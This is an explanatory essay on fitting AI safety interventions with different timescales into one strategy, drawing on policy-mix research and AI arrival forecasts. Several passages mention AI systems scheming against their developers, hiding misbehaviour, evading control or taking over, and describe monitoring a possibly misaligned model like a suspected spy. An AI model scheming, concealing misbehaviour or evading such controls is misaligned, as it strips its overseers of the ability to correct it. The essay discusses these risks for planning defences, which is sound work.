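# Combining AI Safety Interventions with Different Timescales and Institutional Requirements into One Strategy

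## What AI safety interventions are and who carries them out

An AI safety intervention is any deliberate effort to reduce the risk from advanced artificial intelligence. Examples include a research programme in mathematics, a company's rules about who may use its newest model, a state law, a treaty between rival governments, and a course for people who will test AI systems. These interventions address severe dangers, such as the possibility that an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon, attack computer networks without human supervision, or escape the control of the company that runs it.

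Many of these efforts are under way at once, and no single authority controls them all. Some take effect almost as soon as someone decides on them, while others need long preparation, and nobody knows how much time there is to prepare. A chief executive can rewrite a company's safety policy but cannot legislate; a legislature can bind companies in its territory but has little power over those abroad; and no one can order a research group to make a discovery. In 2025, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published a map of routes to safety that drew on more than fifty plans. The map's author concluded that different groups should probably pursue different strategies at the same time, each where it has an advantage, while staying loosely coordinated. Different groups already pursue different strategies, but it is much less clear whether anything coordinates them, even loosely. A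 set of interventions that people pursue at the same time is a *portfolio*, whether or not anyone coordinates them.

### Basic terms

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, defined *transformative AI* in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who met this definition misunderstood it. He suspected that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had led them to imagine something much smaller. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed these measures far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

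In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord describes the threshold in terms that are easier to plan around. His examples are that AI could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, that it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this point because many plans need to produce results before it, and events will probably disrupt any that would do so later. Ord admits that the threshold is blurry, and compares approaching human-level AI to hiking up into a cloud, where the walkers can't name the step at which they entered it. This blurriness matters little when planning well in advance.

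The *arrival date* is the unknown date on which transformative AI appears. Forecasts of this date are called timelines, and well-informed people's timelines differ by decades.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the term to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places the heaviest duties on developers that took in more than $500 million in the previous year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a moving standard, under which a system is at the frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A fixed count is simple to apply, but as computing gets cheaper it will cover companies well behind the leaders. The moving standard avoids this, but someone has to judge how large a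 performance gap amounts to a year.

*Verification* is the technical and legal means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It matters most when the parties distrust each other. According to BlueDot Impact, proposals about AI are often modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

### Five families of intervention

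BlueDot Impact's map sorts interventions by the result they aim at. Sorting them by who has to act is more useful for anyone who wants to combine them, and it gives five groups.

Technical researchers at AI companies, universities and non-profit laboratories study how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to limit the damage when they do not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's programme. It distinguishes misuse, where a user intends the harm; misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent; mistakes, where the system causes harm unknowingly; and structural risks, where harm arises between many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault. The programme covers misuse and misalignment.

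Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the system to have the right aims. People may be unable to judge the work of a system more capable than they are, so AI helps them judge it. Their judgments then guide the training, and researchers look for situations in which the system needs more of this oversight. For the second, engineers assume that the training has failed and treat the system like an employee who might be a spy, restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks aside because these often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. They regard technical solutions as half of what is needed and governance as the other half.

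Frontier developers also adopt their own safety practices, which their management chooses. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, staff test whether a model has capabilities that would let someone do severe harm with it. If it does, they tighten access to the model and guard its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy, to keep those capabilities away from people who would misuse them. A company can do all this without anyone's permission, which makes such practices attractive but also leads outsiders to doubt them. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information will not resolve this doubt, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and because companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves.

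Legislatures can make such practices mandatory, as Illinois did for the largest frontier developers in a law its governor signed in July 2026. The law is meant to prevent any single incident in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An incident counts only if the model contributed by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Each large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and have an independent auditor examine its compliance every year.

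The audit requirement comes from one state, Illinois, and no national legislature has adopted it, but lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York, which have similar laws, together account for roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A more serious problem is that the auditors check companies against the companies' own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The legislature prescribed the subjects a framework must address but let each company define its own danger thresholds, so a company with undemanding thresholds may well pass.

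Governments negotiate international agreements on AI because some dangers cross borders and because a country that holds back alone may fear falling behind. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to a modest step that the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry described talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel is meant to keep an accident from growing into a crisis that neither government wants, for instance after an AI-driven cyberattack that nobody ordered has shut down a hospital. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two governments to discuss comprehensive rules for AI.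 One of them, Paul Triolo, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, so even this modest agreement depends on domestic law.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) belongs to an international network of ten members that tries to build common methods for measuring what AI systems can do. The network includes the United States and the European Union but not China.

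These interventions need people who can do the work and organisations to employ them, and universities, non-profits and philanthropic funders try to supply both. *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026) describes an academic programme for people who test AI systems, which accepted 40 fellows from more than 600 applicants. A Valencian research network sponsored the programme and Coefficient Giving funded it. The organisers set it up because government institutes and research laboratories were short of such experts. Training of this kind can prevent a situation in which a law or a company calls for a competent test and nobody can carry it out, though it does not prevent accidents directly.

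Founders of new organisations are also working on this gap. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, as Fortune reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described it as a think tank that works out how to make outside audits effective and universal. It plans to run some pilot audits but not to become an auditing firm.

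### An illustrative portfolio

Questions about how interventions combine are hard to discuss in general terms. Five interventions can serve as a standing example:

1. research on the foundations of alignment, that is, on how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend;
2. a law that requires independent audits of frontier developers;
3. technology to verify limits on the use of AI chips;
4. an agreement between the United States and China that limits the training of AI models;
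5. a programme that trains auditors.

The portfolio is an illustration, not anyone's actual plan, and someone could reasonably choose a different five interventions. Its items are hard to combine because they require different people to act and several are worth little alone. The practices of frontier developers are not a separate item, but auditors would examine them.

Research on the foundations of alignment looks for explanations and guarantees that would hold for AI systems in general, including those more capable than the people who supervise them. Academics, non-profit laboratories and some company teams do this work. They want to prevent a system from having the wrong aims while behaving well under every test its makers can think of. Shah and colleagues describe a trade-off they faced at Google DeepMind between approaches that could give robust theoretical guarantees and improvised,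 empirical ones that have rough edges but are ready sooner. Foundational research belongs to the first group, and it is unclear whether those approaches will be ready in time. The DeepMind team put most of its effort into methods that fit easily into the way companies train models today. In a piece published by Forethought, Ord argues for continuing some long-term work such as foundational research, because work that takes a long time to produce results can be extremely valuable if transformative AI also arrives late.

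The audit law would be a national law like the Illinois act. Legislators would write it, a public authority would enforce it, and private auditors would examine developers. The law is meant to catch those whose safety claims are false or whose practices are careless. Its effectiveness would depend on what counted as an audit. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to look at the whole company, including the models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions.

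Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on information from the company. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more and take less on trust. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out material deception by the company, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. Keeping auditors independent is also difficult. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, a version that preceded the signed act, forbids auditor and developer to hold a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues consider it urgent to explore other ways of paying auditors.

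Verification technology relies on the fact that large-scale training takes many specialised chips, which inspectors can count and engineers can fit with security features, whereas software is easy to copy and hide. Hardware security researchers and chip designers would build the tools. The aim is to prevent undetected cheating on a limit, so the tools are of little use until a limit has been agreed. Some of the current work is on a very small scale. One student listed in the ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* is studying whether a newer style of training, in which models learn by trial and reward, makes it cheaper to spread the work over separate sites, which inspectors would find harder to detect than training in a single building. Another is working on how to verify one detail of the way hardware stores data while it runs a finished model.

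The agreement to limit training would supply that limit. Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate it, and each would have to impose it on its own companies. It is meant to prevent a race in which neither side dares to slow down for safety's sake. The dialogue of September 2026 is not such an agreement, and there is reason to doubt that it will soon lead to one. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Ord is more hopeful. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines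 go wrong*, he said that a US–China treaty on superintelligence is possible. The two views are compatible, because McGuire was speaking of the relationship as it stands, and a treaty may become possible if the relationship changes.

Universities and non-profits would most likely run the programme that trains auditors, with money from philanthropists or governments. The course that Mason-Williams attended is the closest existing programme, but it trains evaluators, who measure what a system does. Auditors may also have to read governance records, interview staff, and trace how a company allocates its computing power. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an accreditation scheme with tiered certificates and specialist endorsements, so that the number of auditors can grow quickly without a fall in quality. The programme should prevent the failure that Brundage describes in his account of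 AVERI, in which auditors produce many low-quality audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit.

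## What makes a set of interventions one strategy

A *strategy* is a portfolio with a goal, an order, and an explanation of how its interventions together reach that goal. The five interventions in the illustrative portfolio are not yet a strategy, because nobody has said what they are jointly for, which of them has to come first, or why carrying out all five would make the world safe. A portfolio that lacks all three elements can still do some good.

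### Portfolio, playbook, plan and strategy

When people asked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, what the plan was for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI, he distinguished a plan from a playbook. To him, a *plan* is for cases like starting a company, where failure is the default and success requires several things that would not happen by themselves. A *playbook* is a set of moves that might each improve the odds. People try several and do more of what works. Karnofsky thinks AI calls for a playbook because he sees a fair chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries, though he does not consider that chance good enough.

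His playbook has four categories:

- **Alignment research.** Modest progress might be enough if the first systems of roughly human ability turn out to be easy to align. A cheap method that worked at every level of ability would do far more.
- **Standards and monitoring.** Even a voluntary standard that companies could game would make careless releases more awkward for them. In the best case, governments would copy the standard into law and the United States would press it on other countries.
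- **A successful, careful AI company.** It could pay for safety work and set practices for others to copy. With a lead of several months, it could put its own AI systems to work on alignment. Karnofsky calls this the trickiest category, and he discloses that his wife is president of the AI company Anthropic and owns a significant stake in it.
- **Information security.** A handful of excellent specialists could make it much harder for a foreign government to steal a powerful model.

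A small success in any category helps somewhat. For every category except security, Karnofsky also describes a success large enough to put the world in a very good position even if the other categories went badly.

People's preference for a plan or a playbook depends mostly on how likely they think disaster is. Karnofsky acknowledges that people who are much more pessimistic than he is feel they need something more like a plan. If failure is nearly certain, slightly improving the odds is not worth much, and only a combination of successes would be enough.

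Karnofsky's moves also depend on each other more than the word "playbook" suggests. He thinks that one convincing demonstration of a model hiding its misbehaviour could greatly strengthen the case for standards. Standards, however, mainly delay the danger. Carl Shulman, in a comment that Karnofsky quotes, supposed that effective computing power grows at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a company that ignored the standard could create the same danger within two years, even if it started with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources. The delay is valuable mainly if alignment researchers use it. A strategy can therefore include both moves that help by themselves and moves that depend on each other, but whoever designs it has to know which are which.

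A set of AI safety interventions resembles a financial portfolio in some ways. An investor who cannot predict which industries will prosper spreads her money across several, and a funder who cannot predict the arrival date can likewise support interventions suited to different dates. In both cases, spreading helps only if the holdings do not all fail for the same reason. But an investor receives the dividend on her shipping shares whether or not she also owns shares in a bank, whereas the verification tools depend on an agreement and the audit law depends on auditors. One part of such a pair may be almost useless without the other. The investor also owns all her shares and can sell them, while no one owns the whole portfolio of AI safety interventions.

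### Four tests of coherence

A set of interventions is *coherent* if it passes four tests:

1. consistency: no part undoes another;
2. order: the preconditions of each step are in place in time;
3. sufficiency: the parts together reach the goal in at least one plausible future;
4. cover: something still works if an assumption fails.

Applying them to the illustrative portfolio requires giving it a goal. Suppose the goal is that nobody builds transformative AI until its makers can show sceptical outsiders that it pursues its intended aims.

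Most of the ten pairs among the five interventions are harmless or helpful. For instance, an agreement that slows training gives alignment researchers more time. The audit law could undermine the agreement, however, so the portfolio is consistent only if legislators write the law well. The law binds only American developers, and if it slows them down while Chinese developers catch up, American politicians may become less willing to accept further limits. But if audits prove cheap and quick, American negotiators can cite them as evidence that outside inspection is practical.

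The order of the steps is a problem in two places. Auditors have to finish their training before the first audits are due, which legislators can arrange by setting a late date and universities by starting the training early. The agreement is harder, because governments that distrust each other are unlikely to sign a limit before they can detect cheating, and engineers have little reason to finish the detection tools until a limit seems likely. The portfolio therefore passes the test only if someone pays for the tools in advance and accepts that the money may be wasted.

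A portfolio is sufficient if it would succeed in at least one plausible future. This bar is deliberately low, because no set of interventions would succeed in every future. In one favourable future, transformative AI is fifteen years away, relations between Washington and Beijing improve, and the two governments agree on a limit that inspectors can check. Researchers find a reliable way to align advanced systems, and auditors confirm that developers use it. Even then, nothing in the portfolio prevents thieves from copying a model's weights or binds developers in other countries. The portfolio is therefore insufficient, though a security requirement in the law and a clause that lets other states join the agreement would partly fix this. A theory of victory is planners' term for a full description of a lasting safe outcome and a plausible way to reach it.

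The interventions protect against some failures better than others. If the talks with China fail, the verification tools will go unused, but the researchers and auditors can continue their work. If transformative AI arrives in two years, the research and the agreement will probably both come too late, leaving only the audits, which can expose a false claim of safety but cannot make an unsafe system safe. If auditors prove too dependent on the companies that pay them, the law and the training programme will both lose most of their value.

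### Criteria from energy policy

Governments have met a similar problem in energy policy, where many laws, subsidies and targets act on the same power companies. *Policy mixes for sustainability transitions* (Rogge and Reichardt, 2016) proposes a common vocabulary for judging such combinations and uses Germany's move to renewable electricity as its example. Drawing on their earlier paper, *Going Beyond Instrument Interactions* (2015), Rogge and Reichardt define a policy strategy as a combination of objectives and the principal plans for achieving them. A *policy mix* contains that strategy, the individual instruments (such as laws and subsidies) and the political processes that produce them. They describe a mix by its consistency, coherence, credibility and comprehensiveness.

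Consistency in their sense ranges from weak, where the elements do not contradict each other, to strong, where they support each other. It applies at three levels: among the objectives, among the instruments, and between the instruments and the objectives. The consistency test for AI interventions requires only the weak form. The audit law and the auditors' programme would be strongly consistent.

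Rogge and Reichardt use the word "coherence" only for processes. A process is coherent when the people who make and carry out policy work systematically and help each other. Six federal departments took part in Germany's energy transition, and disputes over jurisdiction between the environment and economics ministries may have held it back. Britain and Denmark each created a single department for energy and climate. None of the four tests covers coherence in this sense, so a set of interventions could pass all of them even if the officials who negotiate with Beijing never spoke to those who draft the audit law.

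The four tests also omit credibility, the extent to which a policy mix is believable and reliable. Credibility matters wherever people must invest before they see a return. The German renewable energy law guaranteed investors support for twenty years, and someone considering a career in AI auditing would want some assurance that the legislature will not soon repeal the law requiring audits. Rogge and Duetschke (2017) mention two ways other researchers have proposed to gain credibility: building a reputation by keeping past commitments and handing decisions to an independent authority.

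Comprehensiveness comes closest to sufficiency. A comprehensive mix has a strategy and at least one instrument to carry it out, and its instruments are more comprehensive when they address more of the obstacles, including market failures and weak institutions. But a government can address every known obstacle too weakly to meet its target, so sufficiency has to be a separate test.

Rogge and Reichardt come close to the test of order when they observe that interactions between policies change as laws change, so the policies in a mix can stop fitting together. A strategy that passes the four tests this year may fail them in three years. Rogge and Reichardt have no equivalent of cover, probably because German legislators could keep amending their renewable energy law, as they did in 2004, 2009 and 2012, whereas a disaster caused by advanced AI might leave no chance to amend anything. They also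 warn that complete consistency and coherence may be impossible, because interests conflict and many separate bodies make policy. They value consistency and coherence only as means to policies that work.

### A plan that left governments out

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn complained that the world lacked detailed public plans for an early arrival of advanced AI. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He thought it plausible that an AI system could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. He imagined a company that fully expected this, would carry out any plan he gave it, and would accept a delay of at most three months. He thought the lists that others had published, including an earlier one by Karnofsky, were insufficient for such stakes, though he granted that they were not meant as complete plans.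 He wanted AI companies to publish their plans, without the secret parts, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise them.

Hobbhahn then sketched his own plan, which had two minimum goals. The company must keep its model weights secure, and the first AI system that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be *scheming* successfully, that is, secretly working against its developers and getting away with it. The company would use this system to work out how to make the next one safe. He assumed no breakthrough in alignment, no major treaty, and no major legislation in the United States or Britain, though he allowed that outside audits might become mandatory. He wanted foundational research to continue but gave it a lower priority because he considered it too risky a bet with two or three years left.

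He also named faults in the plan that correspond to two of the four tests. The plan was inconsistent, because a company that refuses to pause for more than three months might also refuse to pay extra to keep its models' written reasoning readable. Its cover was also uncertain, because he had combined safety measures without strong evidence that they would fail for different reasons.

One commenter objected to Hobbhahn's claim that leaving out any of the essential measures would very likely end in catastrophe. The commenter argued that close monitoring of a model's readable reasoning might well be enough for the first such system, without a second line of defence. Hobbhahn accepted this and restated his claim to say that leaving a measure out would mean taking more risk than humanity should. This matters for the sufficiency test because a set of measures can be sufficient even if some of them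 are unnecessary. A planner who treats every measure as indispensable cannot decide what to drop when time runs short.

Another commenter, Akash, pointed out that because Hobbhahn assumed governments would not react in time, he had left out work that might make the American government more likely to act, or to act sensibly if it did. Akash thought the assumption reasonable but sketched a plan that emphasized this work. Its supporters would demonstrate dangerous capabilities to officials and choose and rehearse the people who would explain the risks to them. They would also prepare proposals for use if governments suddenly became alarmed, and decide in advance what the other companies should do if one took an insurmountable lead. Akash thought such alarm possible because the release of ChatGPT had drawn Washington into AI more than many people had foreseen, and the attacks of 11 September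 2001 had led to the Patriot Act.

Hobbhahn answered that he would love to see this written out in detail. A detailed plan centred on governments has since appeared. According to *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it includes joint American and Chinese control over the supply of new AI chips.

Hobbhahn's assumption has held up fairly well so far. Illinois now requires audits, and the United States and China have agreed to talks but not to any limits. But Akash's objection still holds, because a planner who treats government inaction as fixed will never fund the work that could change it. The two plans also complement each other, because Hobbhahn's measures could still work if governments do nothing, and Akash's could still help if companies will not protect the public on their own.

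### The argument for a single strategy

The argument for fitting interventions into one strategy has three premises: interventions interact, people can foresee the interactions, and someone can act on what they foresee.

Energy policy offers good evidence that interventions interact, and that two policies with the same broad purpose can work against each other. Under an emissions trading scheme like the European Union's, the authorities cap total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Subsidies for wind farms reduce the demand for permits, so the price of a permit can fall, and other companies then have less reason to cut their own emissions. *Conceptual and empirical advances in analysing policy mixes for energy transitions* (Rogge, Kern and Howlett, 2017) summarises an analysis by del Río and Cerdá, who found this effect more likely under a trading scheme than under a carbon tax.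 This does not mean that all interventions interact strongly. A mathematician can make progress on the foundations of alignment whether or not an audit law passes, and Karnofsky's playbook is an adequate guide for such work.

Interactions are harder to foresee. Del Río and Cerdá also found that the result depends critically on details of design, which nobody knows years ahead. This is why some people object that detailed plans are brittle. A study of Italian biofuels by Falcone and colleagues, which Rogge and colleagues also summarise, supports that objection. It found that the most effective combination of policies depended on whether the country's economic crisis got worse or better. The uncertainty is greater for AI, since a war over Taiwan could end any prospect of an agreement with China. But some dependencies hold whatever the details. A law that requires audits needs auditors however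 legislators word it, and a limit on training needs some way to detect cheating. Planners can write these dependencies down early and leave the rest open.

The weakest premise is that someone can act on the result. China's national emissions trading scheme is a discouraging case. Duan and colleagues interviewed experts and found that mandatory consultation between departments had failed to coordinate the scheme with other climate policies. A main reason was that departments and officials did not want to give up any of their functions. Duan and colleagues concluded that coordination needs leadership from above the organisations concerned. Those departments belonged to a single government, whereas AI safety interventions have no common authority that could impose a strategy.

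A strategy can also emerge without anyone imposing it. Imbert and colleagues compared German and Italian efforts to replace fossil materials with biological ones, especially in plastics. As Rogge and colleagues report, the German government drew up a formal strategy, while Italy's emerged from below with industry in the lead, and both countries count as frontrunners. This is only limited encouragement for AI safety, because European Union policy making linked and reinforced the two countries' efforts, and the United States and China share no comparable body.

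A strategy can let each group choose its own work, provided that the groups whose work depends on each other agree on what they will deliver and when. There are good reasons not to assign people to tasks from a central plan. Karnofsky thinks most people can reasonably choose among his interventions by personal fit, and a gifted mathematician will probably achieve more in mathematics than in whatever work a committee would assign her. Groups that think independently are also less likely to share one planner's mistake. Some people would rather not coordinate specialists at all, but the organisers of an auditing course still have to learn from legislators when the first audits fall due and roughly how many auditors the law will require. That kind of coordination takes little effort and needs no central authority.

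## How long interventions take, and when transformative AI may arrive

The *lead time* of an intervention is the time from starting it to its first useful effect. It differs from the total effort the intervention takes. If ten teachers spend a year training auditors, they put in ten person-years of work, and the first auditors are ready after one year. A mathematician who works alone on a proof for ten years puts in the same effort, but nobody can use the proof until it is finished.

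Extra money or staff can shorten a lead time only if people can divide the work. Suppose a research programme has s years of steps that must be done in sequence and w researcher-years of work that can be done in parallel. With n researchers, it takes about s + w/n years. If s is 4 and w is 20, five researchers need eight years and twenty need five. Two hundred still need slightly more than four years, so no amount of money will produce a result within three. The formula underestimates how long large teams take, because newcomers have to learn the work before they can contribute.

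In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), Ord calls this property of a task its serial depth. He compares such a task to building a skyscraper, where the structure of one storey must be finished before work on the next can start. He was less certain of this factor than of any other in the essay. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how early deep research would have to begin. The uncertainty is especially severe for research on the foundations of alignment, because nobody has a reliable list of the remaining steps.

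Work that finishes long before anyone needs it may also lose value. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) mathematically modelled how fast a funder should spend its money. They assumed that influence over AI developers loses half its value in about 2.8 years, partly because the developers a funder knows may fall behind others. They also guessed that 1 to 30 per cent of the research then being done on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, would still be useful if advanced AI did not arrive until 2050.

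### Which work gains from an early start

Ord argues that research on a specific danger is usually worth more if done later, because people see a threat less clearly the further away it is, an effect he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spent a decade making one kind of AI safe might then learn that the danger lay in another kind, that regulation mattered more, or that the AI industry would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

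Other kinds of work are more useful if they come early. A movement that is training the wrong specialists wastes less effort if it notices sooner, and a student who takes a degree at the start of a career has longer to use it. Early investments also have longer to compound. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought that an early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. He advised people to spend more of the following decade on this kind of preparation and to leave more of the research on specific dangers for later decades. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a danger was real or give the subject enough academic standing to attract others.

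That decade is over. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, with 2050 for a group of leading researchers, so he was planning for 25 to 35 years. Many forecasters now expect much less time. By his reasoning, nearsightedness matters less as the danger comes closer, and there are fewer years left to benefit from recruiting people today. Some of the early growth happened. In *Broad Timelines*, his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier and not knowing what he meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found and which now has hundreds of practitioners.

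### Forecasts of the arrival date

Forecasters disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and most of them are very unsure of their own estimates. Ord contrasts two forecasts. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely appear in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, had a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord thinks that most people should not choose between these views, because well-informed people from several fields hold each one, and dismissing either group means assuming that one's own judgment is better than that of equally informed people.

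Even forecasters known for expecting AI early allow for a wide range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Ord reproduces his early 2026 forecast for AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving within one year, a 50 per cent chance within four, and a 10 per cent chance of taking more than 25 years. Ord's own median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with a 10 per cent chance that it arrives within three years, a 20 per cent chance within five, and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than a century.

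A single date leaves out most of this information. On the Kokotajlo forecast, the chance that transformative AI arrives is 28 per cent during the current American presidential term, 35 per cent during the next one, 13 per cent during the one after that, and 24 per cent later still. A planner who prepared only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong. Uncertainty also does not justify assuming the most convenient date. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and decides to carry on as if it won't. Planners cannot wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it will probably last until transformative AI arrives.

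The later transformative AI arrives, the more the world will also have changed by then. Ord notes that nine years before he wrote, nobody had built a large language model. By 2035, different companies may lead the industry, mass unemployment may have changed what voters want, and American limits on chip exports may have driven China to build a better chip industry of its own. He concludes that people who plan for a late arrival should rely less on current political details and be more open to ideas that could not work today.

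These forecasts give a simple way to compare projects of different lengths. If a project is useful only if it finishes before transformative AI arrives, its expected value is its payoff multiplied by the probability that it finishes in time. On Ord's forecast, that probability is 0.9 for a three-year project and about 0.8 for a five-year project, so the five-year project is the better choice if its payoff is more than about 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as large. On the Kokotajlo forecast, the probability is 0.9 for a one-year project and 0.5 for a four-year project, so the four-year project needs a payoff more than 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as large.

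Even a factor of 1.8 rules out fewer long projects than one might expect, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it in about half of cases. He used to think it was too late for him to write another book, which he reckons would need about five years to have a real effect, but on his forecast the risk of being too late lowers the book's expected value by only a fifth. The calculation is crude because it leaves out any good an audit law does before transformative AI arrives and treats success as equally valuable whatever the arrival date.

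Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since revised their forecasts three times, each time towards earlier dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. It also brought the medians for AI that matches top experts forward by about a year and a half, which would cut the median in Ord's example from four years to about two and a half. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small further change.

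The third revision was much larger. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, had given it an even chance of happening before 2029. If the new forecast is right, a project that finishes in December 2027 has less than an even chance of finishing before such a system exists. Such a system would not yet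 be transformative AI in Ord's sense, but it could greatly shorten the time until transformative AI arrives.

Others read the evidence differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put the chance of such a system in 2027 slightly below one half. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argued that forecasts like these depend on tests that a machine can mark right or wrong, while real research is messier. He looked at data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of real task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests imply. But Naam used little data from Anthropic, which has published less, and METR's estimate was about Anthropic, so they could both be right about the companies they examined.

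Ord made his forecast in March 2026, before any of these revisions, and his median of 2038 may now be too late. His argument for a wide range holds up better, since informed people still disagree about whether 2027 is the decisive year. Mowshowitz reaches a compatible practical conclusion, that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails because events take longer. The arrival date also depends partly on what people do, since an agreement to limit training would delay it.

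### Leverage at different arrival dates

Where people should direct their efforts depends on both how likely transformative AI is to arrive at each date and how much good an effort would do if it arrived then. The second factor is the effort's *leverage*, which may be much higher at one date than at another. In Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

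If transformative AI arrives by 2027, the world will look much as it does now. One of today's leading American companies will very likely be responsible, no binding treaty will exist, and software improvements may make AI more capable very quickly. By 2035, China may be ahead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips, and today's leading companies may have lost their position. Governments will have had a decade to get used to AI as capable as today's. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead. The AI safety field will have had twenty more years to learn and gather resources, but much of the important work may be happening in China, where the field has less influence.

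MacAskill and Taylor distinguish two ways of doing good. *Takeover impact* is how much an effort reduces the probability that AI takes control from humanity, multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. *Trajectory impact* is how much an effort improves that future, for instance by preventing an AI-enabled coup, multiplied by the probability that no takeover happens. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more at dates when the future would otherwise go well, and improving the future is worth more when a takeover is unlikely.

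Each author compared the value of the future at the three dates by estimating and multiplying four probabilities: that no group of fewer than twenty people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources, that no other global catastrophe happens, that enough people with good values hold power, and that society then reflects and bargains well enough to act on those values. The results follow, on a scale where 1 is the best case.

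| Estimate of the future's value without an AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

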